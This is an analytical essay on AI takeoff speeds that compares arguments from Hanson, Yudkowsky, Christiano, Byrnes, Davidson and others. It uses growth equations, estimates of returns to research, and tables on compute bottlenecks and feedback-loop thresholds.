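Hanson answered the chimpanzee comparison in 2008. He thought humans had made a one-time gain when they became able to accumulate knowledge across generations. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that research on human uniqueness traces culture and language to several modest brain improvements, with no clear difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

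Soares could accept nearly all of that. Several modest changes can add up to a crossed threshold, and culture would fit his description of a process that is neither natural selection nor RSI. The remaining disagreement is over whether another gain of this size is still available. Yudkowsky suggested that humans may be barely over the threshold. Speech and writing pass on only part of what a person knows, while AIs could copy whole skills to each other. But he also described how the gain could be mostly used up, since going from passing on nothing to passing on 1 per cent might matter far more than going from 1 per cent to 99. He pointed to the printing press as evidence against this, because it seemed to bring an even larger gain than speech or writing had, although it came long after them. Neither side has a way to measure how much of the gain is left.

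Christiano objects to the comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured survival and offspring, and an ape that was slightly better at making technology gained little from it. That ability could stay near zero for millions of years, then rise quickly when selection happened to favour the traits behind it. AI companies, however, are trying to make their systems useful throughout development. He therefore expects them to find and sell weak early versions of an ability, which would spread the same total gain over a longer period.

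This is a good reason not to apply the human timeline directly to AI. Surprises are still possible, because training also has by-products. GPT-3 could translate and do simple sums, although OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically for either. But once a company notices such a skill, it can measure the skill and train for it, which natural selection couldn't do.

The evidence from language models since 2020 is mixed for Soares. Their breadth supports his side's claim about general ability, but it developed gradually over several generations of models, each of which was already useful. No single model marked a transition like the one from chimpanzees to humans.

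One participant in the 2022 discussion noted that a language model's overall skill at predicting text improves fairly smoothly, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. He expected the ability to combine ideas from different research fields to appear this way, without a long period in which models produced only half an idea. If he is right, average performance would be a poor predictor of when the abilities that matter most for research will appear.

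### Byrnes's simple core of intelligence

Language models may also be the wrong place to look for a threshold. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, predicted in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that they will never reach superintelligence, and that a different, more brain-like method will. He believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, and humans later invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to the brain's design.

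Byrnes thinks that once this new method does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years on the calendar. By his account, the forecast scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gap. He explains the difference with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

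Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect RSI to cause a fast takeoff expect optimisation power to grow enormously. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low, so a few people could produce a sharp rise in capability with no help from AI. He accepts that RSI might shorten the takeoff further, but he thinks the critical part will already be over by the time AI is good enough at research for that.

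Byrnes expects low recalcitrance mainly because he thinks a brain-like system would learn differently from a language model. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful early but, in his view, naturally limits them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, so most of the work would come before anyone found it useful. He compares it to programs like AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human and very little more to bring well past it. Byrnes also challenges gradualists to name the bottleneck. A slow takeoff would require something that lets the new method do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't see what that would be.

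A long comment on *Foom & Doom 1* does name one, inefficiency, because early versions of a new method usually waste computing power. A company would first run such a version on a huge cluster, probably combined with language models and imitation. It could then automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip, roughly the hardware Byrnes has in mind. Even a simple method can take a long time to develop. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could convey much of how modern language models work, yet they took many years to develop.

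The commenter also estimated that a tenfold increase in computing power during AlphaGo Zero's training raised its skill by perhaps two to four standard deviations, measured among human players. At that rate, going from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to one far beyond the best human, at 7.5, would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI that is about level with top human experts, the commenter expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held over the whole distance, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

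These estimates are rough, but they show that a simple method can still need a long period of development. The big clusters could also support Byrnes's case. If a new method suddenly starts to work when the data centres for language models already exist, its developers could scale it up by a large factor almost at once. The comment most weakens his figure of 0 to 30 person-years, which depends on researchers fixing the inefficiencies before the method attracts attention. Byrnes grants that highly profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for long and then arrive suddenly. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

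### Evidence that could decide it

Hanson told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view. The most useful finding would be a small change in the brain's wiring that makes individuals much better at solving problems before they have learned much from other people. That would suggest that a modest design change can produce a large gain without culture. If neuroscientists instead find only more of the same tissue and many small adjustments, that would be evidence for culture and scale. Yudkowsky already grants that human brains look largely like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, but he attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, which are hard to see in anatomy.

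The best evidence for Byrnes's argument would be a new training method whose early versions improve steeply with little computing power or research effort. Researchers could record how much computing power and how many person-years it takes to get from the method's first interesting result to beating language models at real intellectual work. A few dozen person-years would support him strongly, and a decade of expensive scaling would count heavily against him. But he expects the method to look obscure until two years or less before superintelligence, so the lack of such a method today is no evidence against him. His argument could be tested sooner on language models, which he says will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If they do, his main reason for expecting a new method fails.

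## The argument that human-driven progress already shows the takeoff speed

Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people can judge takeoff speed before AI does much of the research, but he thinks the evidence points to a takeoff that lasts years. In 2022 he replied to Soares and Bensinger that AI will probably take over AI research gradually, as it will other work. Forecasters can therefore start from the rate of progress under human researchers.

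His argument has four premises:

- Improving AI is one job among the many that people do.
- AI will become better than people at this job at roughly the same time as at others. Christiano expected a wide spread, and guessed that AI would by then already be superhuman at somewhere between 15 and 60 per cent of tasks.
- AI will take over some parts of the research while people still add value in other parts.
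- AI will therefore speed up research slightly before it speeds it up greatly.

In an online debate the year before, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) had discussed how to infer a speed from premises like these. Suppose people contribute $x$ to the pace of AI progress and AI contributes $y$. At first $y$ is tiny, so the pace is about $x$, the human-driven rate. When $y$ equals $x$, AI is overtaking the human researchers, but the pace has only doubled to $2x$. Christiano estimated that AI systems would need about a year at that stage to become twice as impactful. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds, when doubling it in a year would be enough. He did expect the pace to keep rising. AI research as a whole might go twice as fast, double its speed again six months later, and again three months after that.

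The argument depends most on the premise about partial automation. If AI became good at research well before it became good at other work, but did so in stages, the pace would still climb from the human-driven rate. If AI contributed almost nothing until it could do the whole job, $y$ could go from near zero to many times $x$ in one step, and the human-driven rate wouldn't help predict the new pace. The last premise is hard to deny, but the gap between "slightly" and "greatly" could be years or days. Yudkowsky replied that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it.

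Yudkowsky also returned to the nuclear pile, where the chain reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 but grows at 1.001. For AI, the factor $k$ is the number of further improvements that AI finds because of each improvement already made, and the chain sustains itself only if $k$ is above 1. Christiano thought this threshold unimportant, because even a very weak system can have a $k$ above 1 if it improves slowly enough.

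The arithmetic partly supports him. While people are still making improvements, each one they make leads to a total of $1 + k + k^2 + \dots = 1/(1-k)$ improvements. If $k$ is 0.5, research output is twice what people would manage alone, and if $k$ is 0.999, it is a thousand times as much. AI would therefore have transformed research before the chain could sustain itself. But the formula doesn't determine how long $k$ takes to rise from 0.5 to 1, which might be five years or five days.

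### The output-doubling test

Christiano set out the broader case in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. World output now grows a little under 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent.

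AI Impacts generalised the test to apply it to history, asking whether output had always completed a doubling in $4n$ years or less before it first doubled in $n$ years. Christiano said he chose the threshold so that a takeoff that failed the test would be unlike any plausible precedent. He still gave such a takeoff a probability of about a third.

*Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018) relies on two claims. A worse version of something is easier to build, and a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact. The worse version should therefore arrive and change the world first. The paper names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. It applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement (RSI), arguing that someone should build an AI that improves itself slowly before anyone builds one that does it quickly.

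Yudkowsky disputed the claim about impact, pointing out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Having most of the technology doesn't guarantee a proportionate share of the results. Christiano's answer again depends on competing companies finding and selling the intermediate versions.

The word "slow" is misleading here, because a world economy that doubled in four years would grow as much in that time as it now does in 25. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that readers will take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Christiano thinks AI will transform the world sooner than people who expect a fast takeoff believe, because weaker systems will already have large effects.

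Christiano's test also depends on how quickly people put AI to use. Yudkowsky expected output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until AI ended the world, because he thought regulation would hold back any AI less powerful than that. He argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. A laboratory might also have a powerful prototype that it hasn't yet sold. In either case, a takeoff could fail the test even if AI's abilities had risen smoothly for years.

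The test is also hard to pass if powerful AI arrives soon. Suppose an AI that can double world output within a year arrives at the end of 2030. To finish before then, a four-year doubling would have to start by the end of 2026. If output grew by 3 per cent in the first year, it would have to grow by about 25 per cent a year in the other three. Anyone who expects such an AI within a few years should probably expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even if they agree with him that capability will rise gradually.

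### How much warning a gradual rise gives

Research uplift is how much faster AI research goes because researchers use AI, so an uplift of 1.1 means 10 per cent faster. An invented example shows how much warning a smooth rise in uplift would give. Let people contribute 1 to the pace of research and AI contribute $a$, so that uplift is $1 + a$. Suppose that $a$ doubles with each year's worth of progress, measured at the pace people would manage alone. As uplift grows, a year's worth of progress takes less than a calendar year, so

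$$\frac{da}{dt} = (\ln 2)\,a(1+a).$$

Going from $a_0$ to $a_1$ then takes $\log_2\frac{a_1(1+a_0)}{a_0(1+a_1)}$ years. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for an AI contribution that doubles with each month's worth of progress.

| Research uplift | AI's contribution doubles per year's worth of progress | AI's contribution doubles per month's worth of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.5 | 22 months | 57 days |
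| 1.5 to 2 | 7 months | 18 days |
| 2 to 10 | 10 months | 26 days |

A continuous rise in uplift always gives some warning, but the warning may be too short to use. In the slower case, someone who notices an uplift of 1.1 has about two and a half years before research is going twice as fast. But a 10 per cent gain is easy to miss, and someone who notices only at 1.5 has seven months until uplift reaches 2 and about 17 months until it reaches 10. In the faster case, uplift rises just as smoothly, but the rise from 1.1 to 10 takes little more than three months.

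The example also shows why the human-driven rate matters to Christiano. While uplift is close to 1, a calendar year brings almost exactly a year's worth of human-paced progress, so observers could see early on how quickly AI's contribution was doubling. They would have to assume that it kept doubling at that rate, which can't hold forever because the formula gives infinite uplift a year after uplift reaches 2. How far the assumption holds depends on whether improvements become harder to find.

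### Whether AI research comes before other work

In his older writing, Yudkowsky suggested that people are poor programmers because the brain has no "codic cortex", a region for code comparable to the visual cortex for sight. He thought an AI with such a region might be far better at programming than at other work. Christiano replied in 2022 that real coding models were learning to program with much the same styles and tools as people, and seemed likely to reach human level at about the same time as AI in other fields.

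Tom Davidson, who built a takeoff model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expects AI to automate AI research earlier than cognitive work as a whole. He defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could do all of them. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a 25 per cent chance that this takes less than a year and a 50 per cent chance that it takes less than three, assuming that AI able to do all the tasks arrives by 2100. For AI research tasks alone, the chances of going from 20 to 100 per cent that quickly are 10 and 30 per cent. The economy-wide takeoff looks faster because he expects that, by the time AI can do 20 per cent of all cognitive tasks, it will be doing more than 20 per cent of AI research and already speeding up progress.

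The coding systems of 2026 fit Davidson's order better than Christiano's. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that rejects a fast takeoff, calls today's coding assistants "super-human" and says they are abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs. General models have improved at many other kinds of work too, so the lead in coding may be modest. But software is a much larger part of AI research than of the world economy. If coding stays ahead, the speed-up should appear inside AI companies well before it appears in world output, and Christiano's test will give less warning than he hoped.

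But coding is only part of the research. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, an uplift of about 1.8. Even instant coding would raise uplift only to 2. Christiano predicts this kind of partial automation, in which people still choose the experiments and judge the results.

But the same arithmetic allows a jump later. If coding were instant and AI then learned to do the other half of the work ten times faster, uplift would go from 2 to 20. Christiano expects the human share to shrink gradually, so that people contribute only a little by the time AI replaces them. Yudkowsky answered that this gradual decline didn't happen in Go. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sides with Christiano, pointing to laboratories where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant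 professor for some problems. That is good evidence that someone can do two thirds of a research job without being able to do all of it, but weaker evidence about how long AI will stay at that level.

Christiano himself described one way a bottleneck could cause a hard takeoff. People might be unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day start using it. A long ban on AI-run research could have this effect if AI kept improving in other ways during the ban and the ban then ended abruptly. The rate of human-driven progress would have stayed low throughout the ban, so it would have been a poor guide to the speed of progress afterward.

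### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

One participant in the 2022 discussion expected AI to suddenly become able to combine ideas from different research fields. If that happened, AI might never go through a stage of speeding up one field at a time. On this view, as soon as it understood machine learning well enough to contribute, it could combine that knowledge with neuroscience, chip design and the theory of neural networks, and perhaps make AI 100 times more efficient. Christiano replied that people would develop such designs gradually, each for a modest gain, and that AI would develop them slightly faster than people before it did so radically faster. He didn't think combining fields was a shortcut. If he is wrong, the premise of partial automation is doubtful, because the useful abilities would arrive together.

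Averages could also hide a change of this kind. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the rate of improvement is the same. The essay also discusses the Penn Treebank, a real test of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued the existing trend on this test, but nobody could have worked out from the trend which score would make a model useful. Yudkowsky added that we would know where the jumps fall on the smooth line only if we had watched the same thing happen on other planets.

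In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would be. Christiano suggested the fall in the computing power needed for a given task, or the rise in the quality of results for a fixed investment. Both could improve steadily while the ability to do research jumped. Christiano also said he would predict gradual change on any measure his critics named, including the jobs AI does and the money people pay for it. This was a fair challenge, because nobody can test for a jump that shows up on no measure.

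Research uplift is a better measure for this argument because it counts an ability only to the extent that it speeds up research. If uplift rose smoothly from 1.1 to 2 over a couple of years, it would matter much less whether some particular skill had appeared suddenly. But uplift is hard to measure reliably, so for now forecasters have to infer it from benchmarks and revenue. Smooth growth in those is weak evidence that research ability is also rising smoothly.

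## The argument that the feedback loop sets the speed, and how its strength is estimated

Someone who expects a very fast takeoff can accept every figure for past AI progress and still deny that it limits future progress. People did the research, so its pace was limited by how fast they could think and how many of them companies could hire. Once AI does the research, neither limit applies. Takeoff speed would then depend on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and simply extending the old trend would leave out the main cause.

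*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, quantifies this argument. It starts with a superhuman coder, which it assumes arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that can do the coding work of a company's best engineer, but much faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. For each later milestone, the forecast estimates how long people would need to reach it without AI help or extra training compute, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

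| Next milestone | Time people would need alone | Research uplift over the stage | Forecast arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that matches the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 5 to 25 | July 2027 |
| AI vastly better than any human AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | November 2027 |
| AI far better than people at every mental task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | April 2028 |

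The middle estimates for how long people would take without AI's help add up to 118 years, which the forecast shortens to 13 months. The 118 years are based on human-driven progress. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland looked at how game-playing programs had advanced since AlphaGo to judge how long a scientific obstacle might hold people up. But the assumed speedup from AI determines the result, and there is much less evidence for it. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, since experiments still take time to run and someone has to decide what to try next. The estimate of a 25-fold speedup comes mostly from asking AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

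They give very wide ranges. Their 80 per cent interval for the last stage, with people working alone, runs from 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that they had relied on intuition because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively". The warning is fair and applies equally to anyone who extrapolates a slow takeoff.

### The threshold k and the length of a cycle

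Christiano objects to Yudkowsky's threshold on the grounds that even very slow improvement can have a $k$ above 1. For example, suppose $k$ is 1.5, so every two improvements lead to three more. The number of improvements found per cycle then grows tenfold in just under six cycles. If a cycle consists of designing, training and testing a new model over six months, this growth takes almost three years. With one-week cycles, it takes about 40 days.

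Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* centres on the length of a cycle, which he calls the generation time. Many models of recursive self-improvement (RSI) produce a singularity, which here means only that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Something would stop the real process first, but such a curve may still describe part of the rise. Ord shows that a curve can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, however large the improvements become. He therefore expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can't shorten the cycle any further.

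*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops a quantity much like $k$, modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. This quantity compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In this model, AI development can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be rapid without crossing it. The speed of progress alone therefore doesn't show how strong the feedback loop is.

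### Estimating the loop from human-driven progress

The loop's strength depends partly on how much progress extra research buys, and that can be estimated from years when people did the research. Economists use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, so that $A$ doubles when the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves. Let $R$ be research input, such as the number of researchers. Then

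$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} R^{\lambda}.$$

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much research speeds up when more of it is done at once. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research if $\lambda$ is 1, and less than doubles it if $\lambda$ is lower, because the researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises.

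Suppose that research input grows at a steady rate $n$ and efficiency settles into steady growth at a rate $g$. The right side must then stay constant, which requires $\lambda n = \beta g$. Efficiency therefore grows at $g = \lambda n/\beta$, and

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g}{n}.$$

This ratio, $r$, is the returns to research, meaning how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Anyone who can measure the two growth rates can estimate $r$ without data from a period of recursive self-improvement.

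Now let AI take over the research. With a fixed stock of chips, the amount of AI labour is proportional to how efficiently the chips run AI, so $R = cA$ for some constant $c$. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate of $\theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, so that $r$ is above 1, growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If $r$ is below 1, efficiency keeps rising but ever more slowly. (Ord uses the letter $r$ for a different quantity, $1+\lambda-\beta$, which passes 1 at the same point.)

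The estimate is fragile because the same record of progress can support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as research input. Suppose software efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles. If researchers are the input, $r$ is $\ln 3/\ln 2$, or about 1.6, and the loop accelerates. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If computing power is the right input, and it grows 4.5-fold a year, $r$ is $\ln 3/\ln 4.5$, or about 0.7, and the loop slows down.

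The next table continues the example and shows how long ten doublings of efficiency would take if the first doubling after AI takes over needed one month.

| Research input | r | Ten doublings if λ = 1 | Ten doublings if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, doubling each year | 1.6 | 4 months | 6 months |
| Computing power, growing 4.5 times a year | 0.7 | 41 months | 19 months |

A loop with $r$ below 1 can still produce a thousandfold gain in efficiency within four years, which would be extraordinary. The starting speed matters as much as $r$. If efficiency triples yearly under human-driven research, it doubles every 7.6 months, so a first doubling in one month assumes that AI has already made research more than seven times faster. Without that initial boost, ten doublings would take about two and a half years in the first row and 26 years in the second, if $\lambda$ is 1. We can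 estimate the rate before the boost and a rough value of $r$ from human-driven progress, but not the size of the boost.

### Published estimates of r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applied the growth equation to several kinds of software and to the American economy. It compared the simple ratio of growth rates with estimates from statistical models that allow for chance and uneven growth. In the table below, SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best way to share out limited resources.

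| Field and period | Research input | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess program, 2013–2024 | Tests run per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
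| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |
| US economy, 1948–2014 | Researchers | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if research helps at all | 0.27 |

Each range covers the middle 90 per cent of the probability. For vision and reinforcement learning, the two fields closest to modern AI, the estimates are above 1, but the ranges extend well below it.

Chess has the best data and is the clearest example of how the simple ratio can mislead. Stockfish's efficiency grew by about 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so the ratio is 2.4. The statistical model gives about a third of that, which is below 1 instead of above it, though not significantly below. Simple division is reliable when both quantities grow at steady rates, or when $\lambda$ is large. Neither was true of Stockfish, which also made a sudden jump in 2020 when its developers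 added a neural network.

The other four software estimates each rest on a single figure for the overall growth of efficiency, which Erdil and colleagues combined with a deliberately vague starting assumption. That assumption alone put $r$ between 0.03 and 37.5. The single figure narrowed this range a great deal, but it couldn't test whether the equation was right. For the American economy they had 67 years of data, yet still couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Researcher numbers and productivity rose so closely together that, for estimating $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, the 67 years were worth about three independent observations. This is a serious problem for estimating takeoff speed, because when growth is smooth enough to make $r$ easy to calculate, $\lambda$ is hard to estimate.

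Researchers must also judge which inputs to count. A narrow count, such as the people working on the best chess programs, usually grows faster in a new field than a broad one, such as everyone working on game-playing programs, and so gives a lower $r$. Erdil and colleagues note that counting only people can miss the contribution of growing computing power.

The data for language models are no better. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) presents estimates for language models, vision and reinforcement learning, and the ranges again include values above and below 1. Ho and Whitfill put much of the probability above 1 but warn that the measures of input and output are very imperfect. These estimates make an accelerating loop hard to dismiss, but they are too weak to make it the default expectation.

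### Compute bottlenecks

The condition that $r$ must exceed 1 assumes that AI can supply all of the research input. But experiments also need chips, and better AI researchers don't create more chips. Suppose labour's share of research input is $s$, so that 1 per cent more labour adds $s$ per cent to research input, and the computing power for experiments stays fixed. As AI labour grows with efficiency, research input grows only as $A^s$. The loop then accelerates only if $r$ is greater than $1/s$. If labour's share is a half, $r$ must exceed 2, and if it is a third, $r$ must exceed 3. Of the estimates above, only the one for SAT solvers exceeds 3.

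The figure of a third has some support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing some leading models. It also cites an estimate that experiments, rather than final training runs, used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024.

How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Suppose labour and experiments start out equally important, and a company gets 1,000 times as much labour but no more computing power. If labour and experiments are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), research input only doubles. At an elasticity of 1, it rises about 32-fold, and at 2, about 266-fold. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate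 the real elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson (2025) answer in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. If the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments whenever efficiency doubles, the supply of experiments also grows with $A$, and the original condition on $r$ applies again. Faster training would also shorten the cycle.

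Their answer assumes that researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size. It fails if experiments must grow along with the best models, because the efficiency gains then go into making each experiment bigger instead of running more of them. It is hard to tell from the historical record which is the case, since companies have been expanding their computing power and improving their algorithms at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In the extreme case, a new algorithm would be of little use until someone had built the data centre to run it, and a feedback loop that relied on software alone would stall. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms for large computers because companies were building large computers. With a fixed stock of chips,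 researchers might look for different kinds of improvement.

### From returns to research to a test of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues turn all this into a test that someone could repeat each year. In their model, growth in AI capability sustains its own acceleration, without any growth in staff or chips, if

$$r \times \varepsilon_R \times \varepsilon_C > 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1 per cent rise in capability, and $\varepsilon_C$ is the percentage rise in capability from a 1 per cent rise in software efficiency. Capability is measured as the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The exponential is used because each extra point on the index stands for a fixed proportional gain in capability.

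They set $r$ at about 1, because software efficiency and research input have each been growing roughly threefold a year. They put $\varepsilon_C$ at about 6.5, based on the relation between ECI scores and training compute. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

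To see how close the industry is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Researchers had no firm evidence then that AI sped up engineering at all. By 2026, staff at Anthropic were reporting a fourfold speed-up. That averages 9 per cent a point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold, which would have required research effort to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. They also think the effect of each point has been growing, so an average over the whole period may understate its present size.

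A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. On these figures, the product in the test is about 0.56. If it stayed there, software efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop ($1/(1-0.56) \approx 2.3$), though sustaining that pace would require continued growth in staff or chips.

The verdict also depends on $r$. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, from Anson Ho, that software efficiency improves tenfold a year once every part of development is counted. With research input still tripling, $r$ would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to between 7 and 8 per cent a point. The reported 9 per cent would then be enough. If the true speed-up is twofold rather than fourfold, each point adds only about 4 per cent, which is below the threshold under either estimate of $r$. In a note for METR, a non-profit that tests AI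 systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A deeper problem with the test is that dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research input gives $r$ exactly only while efficiency grows at a constant rate. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect that to continue if AI starts to drive the research, so the method becomes less reliable as the loop begins to matter. In an early sign of this problem, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research input may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would make the older estimate of $r$ out of date.

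These estimates also assume that AI researchers add to progress in the same way that extra human researchers did. Yudkowsky would reject this, because his argument was about better minds rather than more of them. Ord makes a similar point about models that equate AI labour with chips multiplied by efficiency. These models describe an explosion in the amount of labour, but AI could also use its research to become more intelligent, so he treats them as something of a lower bound. That is reasonable if the efficiency model is otherwise right, but if the value of $r$ is too high, the lower bound would be too high as well.

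### Davidson's forecasts

Tom Davidson has built or helped to build several models that turn such figures into forecasts. In the takeoff model he made for Open Philanthropy, both software and hardware follow the growth equation, and investment rises as AI becomes more useful. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) as AI able to do a fifth of them. In his simulations, AI's help with research shortens the time between the two by a factor of about 2.5. A takeoff that lasts three years with the feedback loop would therefore last seven or eight without it, with rising investment and ordinary research still driving much of the progress.

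Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, leave out hardware and consider only software progress after AI can do all AI research. They give about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress happens in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress does. Both this paper and the one by Eth and Davidson draw heavily on Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates of $r$, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

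Ten years of progress corresponds to a roughly ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency, more than machine learning has achieved in its whole history. Nobody has observed $r$ over a gain that large, and Davidson thinks there is a good chance that it would fall below 1 along the way, even if it started above 1. The model also needs an estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, which he based partly on experts' guesses. When a reader objected that nothing in the paper ruled out a much more distant limit, Davidson agreed that he had probably understated the uncertainty. A limit close to today's level would end the loop quickly even if $r$ were high, so this guess affects the result as much as the better-studied numbers do.

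*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the rest of the economy in its model. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition, which people who expect bottlenecks doubt because they think a few essential tasks will be automated slowly.

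### Losses in the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. His reasons come mainly from experience training language models, and each points to a weakness in a different part of the feedback loop.

AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test. Lambert argues that a lower error doesn't reliably make a model more useful, and that the best researchers succeed by making many ideas work together. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a similar limit in one version of their model, where AI improves only one of two components and the computing requirements of the two add up. The other component limits the gain, just as the rest of a project does when AI speeds up only the coding. Growth therefore speeds up only temporarily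 unless AI also learns to improve the other component.

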